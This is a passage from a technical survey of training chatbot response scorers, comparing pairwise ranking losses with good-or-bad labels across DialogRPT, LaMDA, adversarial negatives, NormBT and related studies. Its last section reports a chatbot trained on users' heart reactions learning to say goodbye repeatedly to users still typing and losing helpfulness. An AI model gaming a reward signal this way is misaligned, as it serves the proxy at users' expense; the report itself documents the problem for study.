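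Suppose four responses have these probabilities in the conversation about the shedding cat:

| Response | Human | Model | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about saving the fur | 2% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Dull remark that brushing helps | 1% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| "Haha, really?" | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Complaint about packed trains | 0.00001% | 0.00001% | 0.0001% |

The best scores then depend on which comparisons the loss includes. The three-term loss has no simple formula for its best scores, but they rank responses nearly by $\rho$, so the last column gives $\log \rho$.

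| Response | Human over random | Human over model | Human over both | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about saving the fur | 9.9 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Dull remark that brushing helps | 9.2 | −2.3 | −1.6 | 0.1 |
| "Haha, really?" | 0 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Complaint about packed trains | −2.3 | 0 | −1.7 | −1.7 |

A scorer trained with only random responses for contrast barely separates the joke from the dull remark, because both are about a shedding cat. If it is trained with only model responses instead, it ranks the complaint about trains above the dull remark, because the model almost never produces that complaint in this conversation.

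### DialogRPT: testing the comparisons separately

Microsoft's DialogRPT, a set of scorers for Reddit comments, provides a test of this. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020), Gao, Zhang and colleagues trained three of the scorers on pairs of human comments. The better comment was the one with more direct replies for the first scorer, a longer discussion beneath it for the second, and a higher count of upvotes minus downvotes for the third. Because popularity also depends on timing and audience, they paired only comments that responded to the same context and appeared within an hour of each other. The gap in feedback also had to exceed a threshold.

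Two more scorers learned to rank a real comment above a negative, the worse response in a training pair. One trained on 40.7 million pairs in which the negative was a random human comment. The other added 5.3 million pairs in which DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit, generated the negative. For the added pairs, Gao and colleagues used only highly rated human comments because DialoGPT's responses could sometimes pass for human. All five scorers had 355 million parameters and a scalar head, and were trained with the pairwise logistic loss.

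The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each scorer ordered correctly.

| Training pairs | More replies | Longer discussion | More upvotes | Human over random | Human over generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More replies | 76.4 | 69.3 | 60.1 | 51.7 | 64.4 |
| Longer discussion | 74.9 | 70.1 | 58.8 | 51.2 | 64.7 |
| More upvotes | 65.9 | 60.2 | 68.3 | 52.6 | 66.7 |
| Human over random | 55.8 | 55.2 | 52.2 | 84.3 | 41.3 |
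| Human over random and generated | 56.0 | 55.8 | 52.2 | 86.4 | 88.0 |

The scorer trained only on random negatives ranked the human response above DialoGPT's in 41.3% of 5,000 test pairs, which is too far below 50% to be chance. Gao and colleagues explain that the generated responses were relevant enough to score highly, and cite an earlier study in which people also rated DialoGPT's responses as more relevant than human ones. A chatbot tends to stay on topic more than people on Reddit, who go off on tangents.

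Adding generated negatives fixed this and slightly improved accuracy on random ones. Accuracy on comparisons between human comments barely changed, staying between 52% and 56%. The scorers trained on feedback had the opposite weakness. They were near chance at rejecting random comments because both comments in each training pair responded to the same context, so relevance rarely distinguished them.

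Another of the paper's results fits the mutual-information formula. For a fixed context, ranking responses by mutual information is the same as ranking them by how well they predict the context. Gao and colleagues ranked responses this way using a version of DialoGPT run in reverse. On DailyDialog, a dataset of everyday conversations, it found the true response among 19 random ones 45.7% of the time, compared with 17.6% for ordinary generation probability. The scorer trained on random negatives reached 62.1% without training on DailyDialog.

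Combining the scores worked best for reranking, which requires choosing among model responses. Gao and colleagues asked five judges to compare the responses in each of 1,000 machine-generated pairs. A weighted sum of the three feedback scores agreed with the judges 62.9% of the time. Multiplying that sum by the score from the scorer trained on both kinds of negative, with each score treated as a probability, raised agreement to 79.2%. DialoGPT was much weaker than today's chatbots, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

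### What the model-over-random term adds

DialogRPT ranks human responses above both model and random responses but never compares the latter two with each other, so it may give them similar scores. In the "human over both" column above, the dull remark scores −1.6 and the complaint about trains −1.7. The model-over-random term separates them clearly. This could matter in reranking when none of the 20 candidates is lively and a few are off topic.

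Only the model-over-random term treats the model response as the better one. The human-over-random term trains the scorer to recognize relevance with human text as the positive example, but the scorer has to rate the relevance of model text when it reranks.

The model-over-random term also discourages the scorer from satisfying the human-over-model term just by rewarding human style. Random responses come from the same dataset as human ones and share their style, so rewarding it increases the model-over-random term. When all the scores are equal, the two effects cancel. At the later scores of 2, 1.5 and −1, the error on the human-model pair is about five times the error on the model-random pair, so the model-over-random term does little to discourage rewarding style.

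These arguments are mathematical, and neither Lu and colleagues' ablation nor DialogRPT's cross-tests measures what the term contributes. The order predates Diamante. Lin, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *The World is Not Binary*, trained models to rank true responses above generated ones and generated ones above random ones. They wanted to teach them finer differences than "relevant" and "irrelevant", and to make the training negatives more like the responses a system has to reject in use.

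*Towards Quantifiable Dialogue Coherence Evaluation* (2021) also trains on several levels of quality, but with a different loss. One part separates the average scores of the levels, another keeps scores within a level close together, and a third puts the levels in the right order. The third part is necessary because the first would be just as low if the worst responses scored highest. In Diamante, each pairwise logistic term both separates two scores and puts them in the right order.

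One could test the model-over-random term directly by training the same scorer with and without it, then asking people to compare the responses each version picks from the same candidates.

### The limits of random negatives

A scorer can reject most random responses by checking whether their words suit the topic. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, found signs of this in several scorers trained on random negatives. When they reversed the word order of suitable responses, making them nonsense, the scorers still accepted 60% to 80%. The strongest scorer, DEB, accepted 60.0%, down from 87.9% for the originals. DEB is based on the language model BERT and was trained on hundreds of millions of Reddit exchanges before training on the paper's dataset.

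Sai and colleagues also had people write adversarial negatives, which reuse words or ideas from the context but do not work as responses. For the cat owner's question, an adversarial negative might be "The cat café is open every evening in spring." DEB classified 88.3% of responses correctly when the negatives were random but only 66.8% when they were adversarial. Most of its mistakes came from accepting adversarial negatives.

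Some random responses fit the conversation they are paired with. "Haha, really?" fits the cat conversation and many others. Training can still treat such a response as the worst of the three, which makes it a false negative. Sai and colleagues had annotators check 500 random negatives, and 95% were irrelevant, but the researchers had already avoided short responses that might suit any context. Lu and colleagues describe no such filter. If 5% of Diamante's random responses also fit their new context, about 3,900 quadruples per epoch would contain a false negative.

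Diamante limits the damage by drawing new random responses in every epoch, so the same false negative is rarely paired with the same context twice. These false negatives may even be partly useful. Generic responses appear often in the random draw and therefore get low scores, and a chatbot that avoids them is probably more engaging, although a short, generic response is sometimes the right one.

### Making the negatives harder

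Training on adversarial negatives helps scorers reject them, but easy negatives are still needed. Sai and colleagues trained DEB and an older type of network, RUBER-Large, on different negatives. The table gives the percentage of responses that each model classified correctly.

| Negatives in training | DEB, random test | DEB, adversarial test | RUBER-Large, random test | RUBER-Large, adversarial test |
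|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.3 | 66.8 | 82.4 | 68.9 |
| Adversarial | 86.2 | 82.0 | 64.0 | 90.5 |
| Both | 88.7 | 92.7 | 79.9 | 86.5 |

RUBER-Large lost 18 points on random negatives when it was trained with only adversarial ones. It could apparently learn to spot the adversarial responses without learning much about relevance. This is a good reason to keep random responses in the quadruple even after they become easy.

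Writing adversarial negatives by hand is slow, so researchers have looked for faster ways to get them. *GRADE* (2020) selects existing utterances that resemble the true response, using two methods. The first retrieves related utterances with a search engine and takes the one in the middle of the results, which presumably reduces the risk of choosing a response that would also have been suitable. The second samples 1,000 utterances and picks one of the five closest in meaning to the true response.

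In *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) generate negatives with a language model. Their first method blanks out parts of a relevant response and fills the gaps as if the response belonged to a different conversation. Their second takes keywords from the real context, sometimes replaces them with related words, and writes a response that uses them but replies to a different context. The results stay on topic but contain mistakes that chatbots make, such as describing yesterday when asked about next Monday, or speaking as the wrong person.

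On Sai and colleagues' adversarial test, a BERT scorer trained on random negatives was 77.8% accurate. The two methods raised this to 87.5% and 87.0%, and human-written negatives raised it to 91.2%. Accuracy on random negatives hardly changed.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,500 human ratings, mostly of model responses. The correlation was 0.30 for random negatives, 0.35 for human-written ones and 0.38 for the keyword method. Human-written negatives did best on the adversarial test but not on this comparison, perhaps because people don't naturally make the same mistakes as chatbots.

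Harder negatives don't always help. In *GraphWOZ*, Walker, Ultes and Lison (2022) trained a robot receptionist to rank responses and got similar results whether the negatives were random or chosen for their similarity to the true response. But their dataset had only 119 conversations about a narrow set of tasks, so it may have been too small to reveal a difference.

### Testing scorers on chatbots' own responses

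Even a scorer that handles adversarial negatives well can do poorly at choosing among real candidates. *MERCY* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023) tested existing scorers on responses from several chatbots. The table shows how often people had judged a scorer's top choice acceptable.

| Scorer | Human-written responses | Chatbot responses in human conversations | Chatbot responses in live chats |
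|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 49.4 | 58.4 | 48.2 |
| DEB | 99.4 | 63.0 | 52.1 |
| Gupta and colleagues' keyword method | 98.5 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| DialogRPT | 38.8 | 51.5 | 49.7 |

DEB and the keyword method were almost perfect on the human-written set, which comes from Sai and colleagues' dataset and resembles both methods' training data. On chatbot responses they were only a few points better than random choice, and DialogRPT was worse than random choice on two of the three sets. The labels may explain some of the shortfall in live chats, since the crowd workers missed some good responses.

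Training on rated chatbot responses did not solve the problem by itself. Afterward, DEB's top choice was acceptable 63.3% of the time in human conversations and 51.5% of the time in a re-rated sample of live chats. A new model reached 69.1% and 55.6%. It takes all the candidates together as input, along with a language model's comments on each one, which is less convenient than scoring each response separately. However, Ghazarian and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hedayatnia and colleagues in which training on chatbot responses from real user conversations worked better than training on synthetic negatives.

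Diamante's model responses have an advantage over written or synthetic negatives. PLATO-XL generated them, and a retrained PLATO-XL generates the candidates for reranking, so the two sets should contain similar mistakes.

Askell and colleagues' pretraining results suggest that human-model pairs help most when the final task also contains model text. They trained a language model to imitate the better comments in their Reddit pairs, then replaced each worse comment with one the model generated. Scorers pretrained on these pairs later learned to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage significantly better than those pretrained on human-human pairs. They were also somewhat better at judging summaries, but results on five ethics tests were mixed. Models wrote all the wrong continuations and many of the summaries, whereas the ethics tests contained only human text. Some of the gain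 may therefore come from recognising model text, which is of little use in reranking.

A related experiment by the same group illustrates this limit. They trained a network to estimate whether each token came from a person or a model, and used it to pick from 100 model-generated completions of a passage. This worked less well than selecting by the language model's own probabilities. The researchers explain that such a network estimates the ratio of human to model probability, so multiplying that ratio by the model's probability should recover the human probability. Selecting by this product worked better than selecting by the language model's probabilities alone. The ratio can be high simply because the model rarely produces a response.

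### When very different responses dominate training

Random responses differ more from human responses than model responses do, and this difference can affect the size of each update. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, analyse the gradient with respect to the network's parameters instead of the scores. For the weights $w$ of the scalar head, a pair with margin $d$ has the gradient

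$$\nabla_w \ell = -\sigma(-d)\,(h^+ - h^-),$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the hidden states of the better and worse responses. Its length is the pair's error multiplied by the distance between the two hidden states. If the network represents two responses almost identically, their gradients nearly cancel, even when the scorer has them in the wrong order.

For the rest of the network, the same product gives only an upper bound on the gradient, and the bound assumes that the network's behaviour changes smoothly with its representations. But when Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly equal errors, the gradient was consistently larger for pairs that were further apart. Ding and colleagues attribute their role-play result to weak gradients from closely matched responses, and this finding makes their explanation more plausible than it would be from the score gradients alone.

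Xie and colleagues' correction, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance:

$$\ell_{\text{NormBT}} = -\frac{\mu}{\lVert h^+ - h^- \rVert + \epsilon}\,\log\sigma(d).$$

Here $\mu$ is a running average of the distance in recent batches, which keeps the typical weight near 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training treats the weight as fixed, so the network cannot lower its loss just by moving representations apart. The correction needs almost no extra computation because the hidden states are already available.

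Xie and colleagues tested NormBT with two small language models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs. The table gives the change in RewardBench accuracy relative to the ordinary loss, in percentage points.

| Model and training data | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.3 | +1.3 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +5.2 | +1.7 |
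| Gemma 2B, Skywork | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.3 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +7.6 | +1.2 |

Most of the improvement is in reasoning, where a correct solution and a flawed one may differ by a single step. The chat results are mixed, and difficult chat barely changes, so the benefit for a dialogue scorer is uncertain. The Gemma scorer did choose better responses with NormBT when picking from up to 402 candidates, according to a larger preference model. NormBT needs its running average, because without it the Gemma scorer's average fell to 67.8, below the 72.3 of the ordinary loss.

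Xie and colleagues did not test quadruples or random negatives, so the implications for Diamante are inferred. Suppose the hidden states of the human and model responses are 1 unit apart, and the random response is 5 units from each. At the start of training, when all the errors are equal, the human-model pair supplies only 1/11, or 9%, of the summed gradient lengths for the scalar head. When the human, model and random responses score 2, 1.5 and −1, the pair accounts for 75% of the summed errors but only 38% of the summed gradient lengths. The gradients from the two pairs with the random response also point in nearly the same direction, so they reinforce each other. Training would still shift towards the human-model comparison as the random responses became easy to rank, but more slowly than the errors alone would imply.

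NormBT would speed up that shift in Diamante, but it has two possible drawbacks. It would give the three pairs different weights, which breaks Khetan and Oh's condition for estimating score gaps correctly from rankings. It would also strengthen the updates from pairs where the human response is only a light edit of the model response. That helps if the edit fixed a real problem, but if the annotator just changed a word to suit their taste, the scorer learns more from noise.

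## Ranking pairs compared with labelling responses good or bad

Nearly all the losses so far compare responses within a context. Binary discrimination instead trains the scorer on one labelled response at a time, usually with binary cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\text{good}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(c, r)\big), \qquad \ell_{\text{bad}} = -\log \sigma\big(-s(c, r)\big).$$

Here $\sigma(s)$ is the predicted probability that the response is good. This loss is the pairwise logistic loss with the other response's score fixed at 0.

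### What the binary loss converges to

Take one context and let $\alpha$ be the share of its training labels that are good. Let $p_G(r)$ and $p_B(r)$ be the probabilities that the good and bad sources produce response $r$. The expected loss for that response is

$$-\alpha\, p_G(r) \log \sigma(s) - (1 - \alpha)\, p_B(r) \log \sigma(-s).$$

The derivative is zero when $\sigma(s)/\sigma(-s)$, which equals $e^s$, matches the ratio of the two weights. The best score is therefore

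$$s^*(c, r) = \log \frac{p_G(r \mid c)}{p_B(r \mid c)} + \log \frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

If human responses count as good and model responses as bad, the first term is the log-ratio that the pairwise loss also converges to. Given unlimited data, both losses then rank the responses in a context identically. However, the binary loss sets the constant to the log odds of a good label, while the pairwise loss leaves it free.

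With equal numbers of good and bad labels, the joke about saving the fur scores 3.0 and the dull remark −2.3. With nine bad labels for every good one, both scores fall by $\log 9$, or 2.2, to 0.8 and −4.5. A score of 0 means that a response is equally likely to be labelled good or bad in the training data. A developer who changes the mix of labels has to move any threshold by the same amount as the scores.

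With three sources, the developer must also decide whether a model response counts as good or bad. The table gives the best scores for both choices, using the probabilities from the cat conversation and one response from each source.

| Response | Only human counts as good | Human and model count as good |
|---|---|---|
| Joke about saving the fur | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Dull remark that brushing helps | −2.3 | 11.6 |
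| "Haha, really?" | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Complaint about packed trains | −2.4 | −1.6 |

If only human responses are labelled good, the dull remark scores barely above the complaint about trains. If model responses are labelled good too, the dull remark scores above the joke because the model produces it so often. Neither labelling gives the order that the three-term loss is meant to produce. A classifier for all three sources needs two cut-points, as in the proportional odds model.

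### What pairs cancel and what single labels allow

If a model scores a joke 6 and a dull remark 4, the margin is 2 and the pairwise loss is 0.127. With the binary loss, the joke contributes 0.002 if it is labelled good, and the dull remark contributes 4.02 if it is labelled bad. Training with the binary loss therefore keeps changing scores that are already in the right order.

This matters most when some contexts have more good labels than others. For example, half of all contexts might be thank-you messages, where 90% of responses have good labels, and half might be complaints, where 10% do. A classifier that scored only the context would have an average loss of 0.325, compared with 0.693 if every score were 0. It would rank a random good response above a random bad one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. But it would be useless for reranking, because every response to the same message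 would get the same score. Its pairwise loss would stay at 0.693, because anything that depends only on the context cancels.

Labels from real users would often encourage a classifier to learn this shortcut, but Diamante's quadruples would not, because every context in Diamante has the same mix of sources.

Single labels have two advantages. They don't require a second response to the same context, which most responses logged by a deployed chatbot lack. They also support a threshold for accepting responses. If all 20 candidates are poor, a classifier can give them all low scores, and the system can generate more. A pairwise scorer still ranks one of them highest, but its score does not reliably show whether that response is good.

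### When a good classifier is also a good ranker

Comparing every good item with every bad one takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 of each make a million pairs. In *Bipartite Ranking through Minimization of Univariate Loss*, Kotłowski, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier (2011) asked how much ranking quality a developer loses by training a classifier instead.

A classifier can be as accurate as possible without fully ranking the responses. Suppose three responses have probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 of being good. A classifier that outputs only "good" or "bad" is most accurate when it calls the first two good and the third bad, but this leaves the first two tied. The logistic loss avoids this problem because the score that minimises its expected value is $\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$, where $\eta$ is the probability that a response is good, and this score always rises with $\eta$.

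Kotłowski and colleagues also proved a guarantee for classifiers that fall short of the best score. The guarantee uses regret, the amount by which a scorer's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible. The proof has two steps:

1. If one takes differences between the classifier's scores and puts them into the pairwise logistic loss, the regret at most doubles.
2. The regret in ranking error is at most the square root of twice that pairwise regret.

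Ranking error here is 1 minus the AUC. Together, the steps give

$$\text{Regret}_{\text{rank}} \le \sqrt{2 \cdot 2\,\text{Regret}_{\text{logistic}}} = 2\sqrt{\text{Regret}_{\text{logistic}}}.$$

A classifier with a logistic regret of 0.01 has a ranking error at most 0.2 above the best possible, and reducing the regret to 0.0001 lowers that limit to 0.02. This bound is loose for realistic classifiers, but it implies that ranking error approaches its minimum as the classifier improves.

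The bound applies to a balanced loss, which weights the data so that good and bad items count equally. That requires the true share of good items, $p$, which developers can only estimate. Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, removed this requirement and proved that for the ordinary logistic loss

$$\text{Regret}_{\text{rank}} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p)} \sqrt{\text{Regret}_{\text{logistic}}}.$$

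The factor in front of the square root is 2.8 when half the items are good, 7.9 when a tenth are, and about 708 when one in a thousand is. The guarantee therefore becomes very weak when good items are rare.

Gao and Zhou found an even closer link for the exponential loss. With unlimited data, AdaBoost, which classifies single items, is equivalent to RankBoost, which ranks pairs.

Kotłowski and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory. They trained linear scorers with the logistic loss, the exponential loss and a pairwise hinge loss. On simulated data, the ranking errors differed by at most about 0.01. On 11 real datasets, the pairwise method had lower error than the logistic classifier on seven and higher error on four. Most gaps were small, though on one dataset the errors were 0.315 and 0.382. These datasets were tables of features. A pairwise logistic loss might have done better than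 the hinge loss.

The theorems and experiments also concern ranking all items together, whereas reranking compares only responses to the same context. A scorer can rank all items well and still fail at reranking, as the example of thank-you messages shows.

### LaMDA's discriminators

Google's LaMDA, a family of chatbots with up to 137 billion parameters, is the best-known dialogue system to rerank responses using binary discrimination. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) trained a single network to both generate and score responses.

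The labels came from 6,400 conversations between crowd workers and LaMDA. For each response, five other workers judged whether it was sensible, specific to its context and interesting. An attribute counted as present if at least three said yes. Workers considered specificity only if they found the response sensible, and interestingness only if they also found it specific.

For safety, workers held another 8,000 conversations, some on sensitive topics and some meant to provoke bad behaviour. A response counted as safe if, for every safety objective, at least two of three judges saw no violation.

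Thoppilan and colleagues wrote each label as text for the language model to predict. A training example contains the context, a marker, the response, an attribute name and finally a 1 or 0. For the context "What's up?" and the response "not much", one example ends with "SENSIBLE 1" and another with "INTERESTING 0". Only the final digit contributes to the loss.

This is equivalent to binary cross-entropy without a scalar head. Let $z_1$ and $z_0$ be the network's outputs for the two digits before it converts them to probabilities. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the probability of a 1 is $\sigma(z_1 - z_0)$, so $z_1 - z_0$ serves as the score. As in Diamante, judging takes little compute, because the network reads only a few more tokens for each attribute.

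When LaMDA responds to a user, it first discards candidates whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. It then returns the remaining candidate with the highest value of

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

Thoppilan and colleagues gave sensibleness a weight of 3 because this worked well on all their measures. Suppose the joke about saving the fur has probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, and the dull remark has 0.98, 0.90 and 0.10. The joke scores 4.40 and the dull remark 3.94, although the dull remark is more likely to be sensible.

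The LaMDA team also used the discriminators to filter 2.5 million turns of pretraining dialogue. They kept the 800,000 that scored well for safety and quality, then trained LaMDA to write similar responses. They accepted or rejected each turn on its own score, so this step relied on a fixed zero point, which pairwise scores lack.

LaMDA's method resembles ranking because its binary labels also put responses in order. Each quality label requires the one before it, so a response belongs to one of four levels: not sensible, only sensible, also specific, or also interesting. If the network were certain of the labels, the formula would score these levels 0, 3, 4 and 5. This order has one more level than Diamante's three sources provide, and people assign each response to its level directly.

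### The evidence behind Diamante's claim

Diamante argues for ranking over LaMDA's method based on experiments by Askell and colleagues, who studied a different question: when a preference model beats imitation learning. Imitation learning trains a language model only on the good examples and ranks new ones by the probability the model gives them.

They divided their tasks into two kinds. In ranked tasks, quality lies on a continuum, as in choosing the better of two summaries, the most sensible continuation of a passage, or the more pleasant of two scenarios. In binary tasks, an item is right or wrong, as in judging whether a program passes its tests or whether an action is morally acceptable.

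Askell and colleagues found that preference models did much better than imitation learning on ranked tasks and about equally well on binary ones. This indicates that learning from bad examples helps more when quality is a continuum. But the ranked and binary results come from different datasets, and they used the pairwise loss for both, so the results don't show whether ranking pairs trains a better scorer than labelling responses good or bad.

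The weak results on binary tasks may partly reflect how well imitation learning performed. For the programming task, Askell and colleagues generated eight programs for each of about 500,000 functions, tested them and paired correct programs with incorrect ones. The preference model then ranked 100 new programs for each function, but its top choices were little better than those from imitation learning. The language models had already been trained on a great deal of Python, which the researchers suggest made imitation learning unusually effective. They point to a study of mathematical problems, with far less training data, in which a discriminator did have an advantage.

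The quality of a conversational response is closer to a continuum than to a test that a program passes or fails. Askell and colleagues' results are therefore a good reason to expect Diamante's learned score to beat generation probability, as it did, but not to expect it to beat a classifier.

### When binary labels transferred better

Another experiment in the same paper does come close to comparing the two approaches on the same data, and it favours binary labels. In one version of their pretraining on public comparisons, Askell and colleagues first "binarised" the data. Each pair in which $A$ beats $B$ became two new pairs:

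$$\text{GOOD:}A \;>\; \text{BAD:}A, \qquad \text{BAD:}B \;>\; \text{GOOD:}B.$$

The two items in each new pair contain the same text with different labels in front, and the model learns which label fits.

Although the loss is still pairwise in form, this is binary discrimination. Write $u(A)$ for the score of $\text{GOOD:}A$ minus the score of $\text{BAD:}A$. The two new pairs then contribute

$$-\log \sigma\big(u(A)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-u(B)\big),$$

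which is the binary cross-entropy for a good $A$ and a bad $B$.

After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models pretrained on binarised data were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than models pretrained on the original pairs. After fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs, the advantage was about 2 points. Results for individual tasks varied considerably. The binarised data contained twice as many pairs, and each model made one pass through its pretraining data, so longer training might explain some of the gain.

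Askell and colleagues suspect that pretraining on rankings teaches a model a detailed order, much of which it has to unlearn if the next task requires a different one. Good-or-bad labels teach a coarser distinction, so the model has less to unlearn.

The researchers tested this with 676 artificial symbols, such as "AC" and "PQ", placed in a random order. The final task was to learn that order from pairs. Before that, different models trained on versions of the order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. Another model learned only that symbols in the top half were good and the rest were bad.

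The more scrambled the pretraining order was, the more examples the model needed to learn the final order. Pretraining on the most scrambled orders was worse than no pretraining. Pretraining on binary labels helped about as much as pretraining on an order with 40 swaps, which was less than a nearly correct ranking helped but more than a badly wrong one.

The experiment fits the explanation but slightly favours binary labels, because every good-or-bad label came from the correct order while some of the scrambled pairs were wrong. In the real pretraining data, the labels and the pairs contain the same mistakes.

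If the symbols experiment favours either method for Diamante, it favours ranking. Binary labels had the advantage in that experiment when preferences were learned in one task and applied in a different one. Diamante's scorer learns and applies its preferences in the same kind of conversation, so it has little to unlearn.

### Classifiers trained on comparisons

A developer who has comparisons can still train a classifier. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each comparison into two separate examples, with the winner labelled 1 and the loser 0. If the classifier gets both labels right, it also gets the order right, so the chance of a wrong order is at most the sum of the chances of misclassifying each response.

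A classifier trained to label responses good or bad estimates how often a response beats the others it is likely to be compared with, whereas a Bradley-Terry scorer estimates the probability that one particular response beats another. The classifier's scores are enough for reranking if they meet Sun and colleagues' order-consistency condition.

The comparison between ranking pairs and labelling responses good or bad covered more than 12,000 training runs, using prompts from two datasets about helpful and harmless assistants. Six language models generated the responses. An existing preference model supplied the labels in place of an annotator, with artificial errors added. If two responses differed in quality by $\Delta$, the label was correct with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, so a larger $\beta$ meant a more reliable annotator.

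The scorers were small models that took fixed numerical representations of the text as input. One was a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two, a similar network and a set of decision trees, were classifiers. Each scorer picked the best of 500 responses, and the preference model that had supplied the labels then scored the response it picked.

The classifiers generally chose better responses than Bradley-Terry did. With 40,000 comparisons, Bradley-Terry chose better responses when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but its choices got worse faster than the classifiers' as the error rate rose towards 38%. In a second set of runs, with 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, the classifiers did better at every size. Those runs kept the noise at $\beta = 1$, so they don't show whether more data would help Bradley-Terry match the classifiers when few labels are wrong.

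The classifiers' success is surprising because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly: $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is that model with every score multiplied by $\beta$. The pairwise loss was therefore based on the correct model but still performed worse, which suggests that the classifiers work better on limited, noisy data. That advantage may depend on the scorers being small. Diamante trains an entire language model, and a large network could behave differently.

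Sun and colleagues also tested whether the two responses in a comparison need to share a prompt. Scorers trained on pairs of responses to different prompts chose better responses in most settings, even though they always chose among responses to one prompt. The benefit was greatest when responses to the same prompt were nearly equal in quality. Pairing the best of ten responses to a prompt with the worst worked about as well as pairing across prompts.

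This weakens the case for always cancelling the context, but the simulated annotator had an advantage over a real one because it had a consistent numerical score for every prompt and response. A person would find it much harder to say whether a joke about cat fur is a better response to one message than advice about a job interview is to another.

### Comparisons and ratings on the same responses

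HelpSteer2-Preference compares training on ratings with training on pairwise choices, using human labels for both. Its annotators rated helpfulness and also chose between responses, so Wang and colleagues could train both kinds of scorer on the same prompts and responses. The rating models use regression to predict the rating itself, with squared error as the loss. Like binary discrimination, this method scores each response separately, but its labels have five levels instead of two.

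The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The versions had similar accuracy overall but differed in individual categories. The weighted loss multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strongly annotators preferred one response over the other.

| Training | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
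| Bradley-Terry | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 93.7 |

Plain Bradley-Terry did about as well as regression on ordinary chat and better on reasoning, but worse on difficult chat and safety. Weighting by preference strength made up most of the overall difference from regression. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the labels matters less than using all the information in them. A plain comparison leaves out how much better the preferred response was, just as a good-or-bad label leaves out differences among the good responses.

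The two kinds of score also suit different uses. Regression scores usually lie between 0 and 4, and each level has a meaning, with 4 for a perfectly helpful response, so a developer can discard everything below 3. The best Bradley-Terry model, which the researchers improved further by extrapolating its parameters, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark. Those scores are meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. They still work for reranking, but this is a serious limitation when filtering a dataset, as in LaMDA.

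### Learning from users' reactions

Users of a deployed chatbot sometimes react to a response with a thumbs-up or a heart, but they rarely see two responses to compare. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on such reactions at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to choose a heart, which the researchers call a Love reaction. About 0.1% of messages receive one.

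The scorer was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a classification head. Han and colleagues trained it with binary cross-entropy on a million responses, each with up to ten earlier turns. They labelled responses with a heart as positive and all others as negative. To give the model enough positive examples, they raised the share of hearted responses to 10%.

This change raises the log odds of a heart from −6.9 to −2.2, so by the formula for the best score, every score is about 4.7 too high for real traffic. If the scorer gives a response a 50% chance of a heart, the true chance is about 0.9%. The order of the responses does not change.

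A missing heart is also weak evidence that a response was bad, since almost all good responses lack one too. If satisfied users all reacted at the same low rate, the scores would still rank responses by how many users they satisfied. But hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them when a conversation was ending.

Across ten versions of the chatbot, the scorer's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate at which users gave hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using the scorer to check new versions before release, alongside tests of helpfulness and safety.

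They then used it, together with separate scorers for helpfulness and safety, as a reward for training a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. The helpfulness and safety weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied. Each version of the chatbot received at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
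|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is a rise in hearts from 0.10% to 0.128% of messages. The 95% interval for the smaller gain is about 1% to 19%. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one person can send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The chatbots became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the larger weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the chatbot learned to produce the word whether or not the conversation was over.

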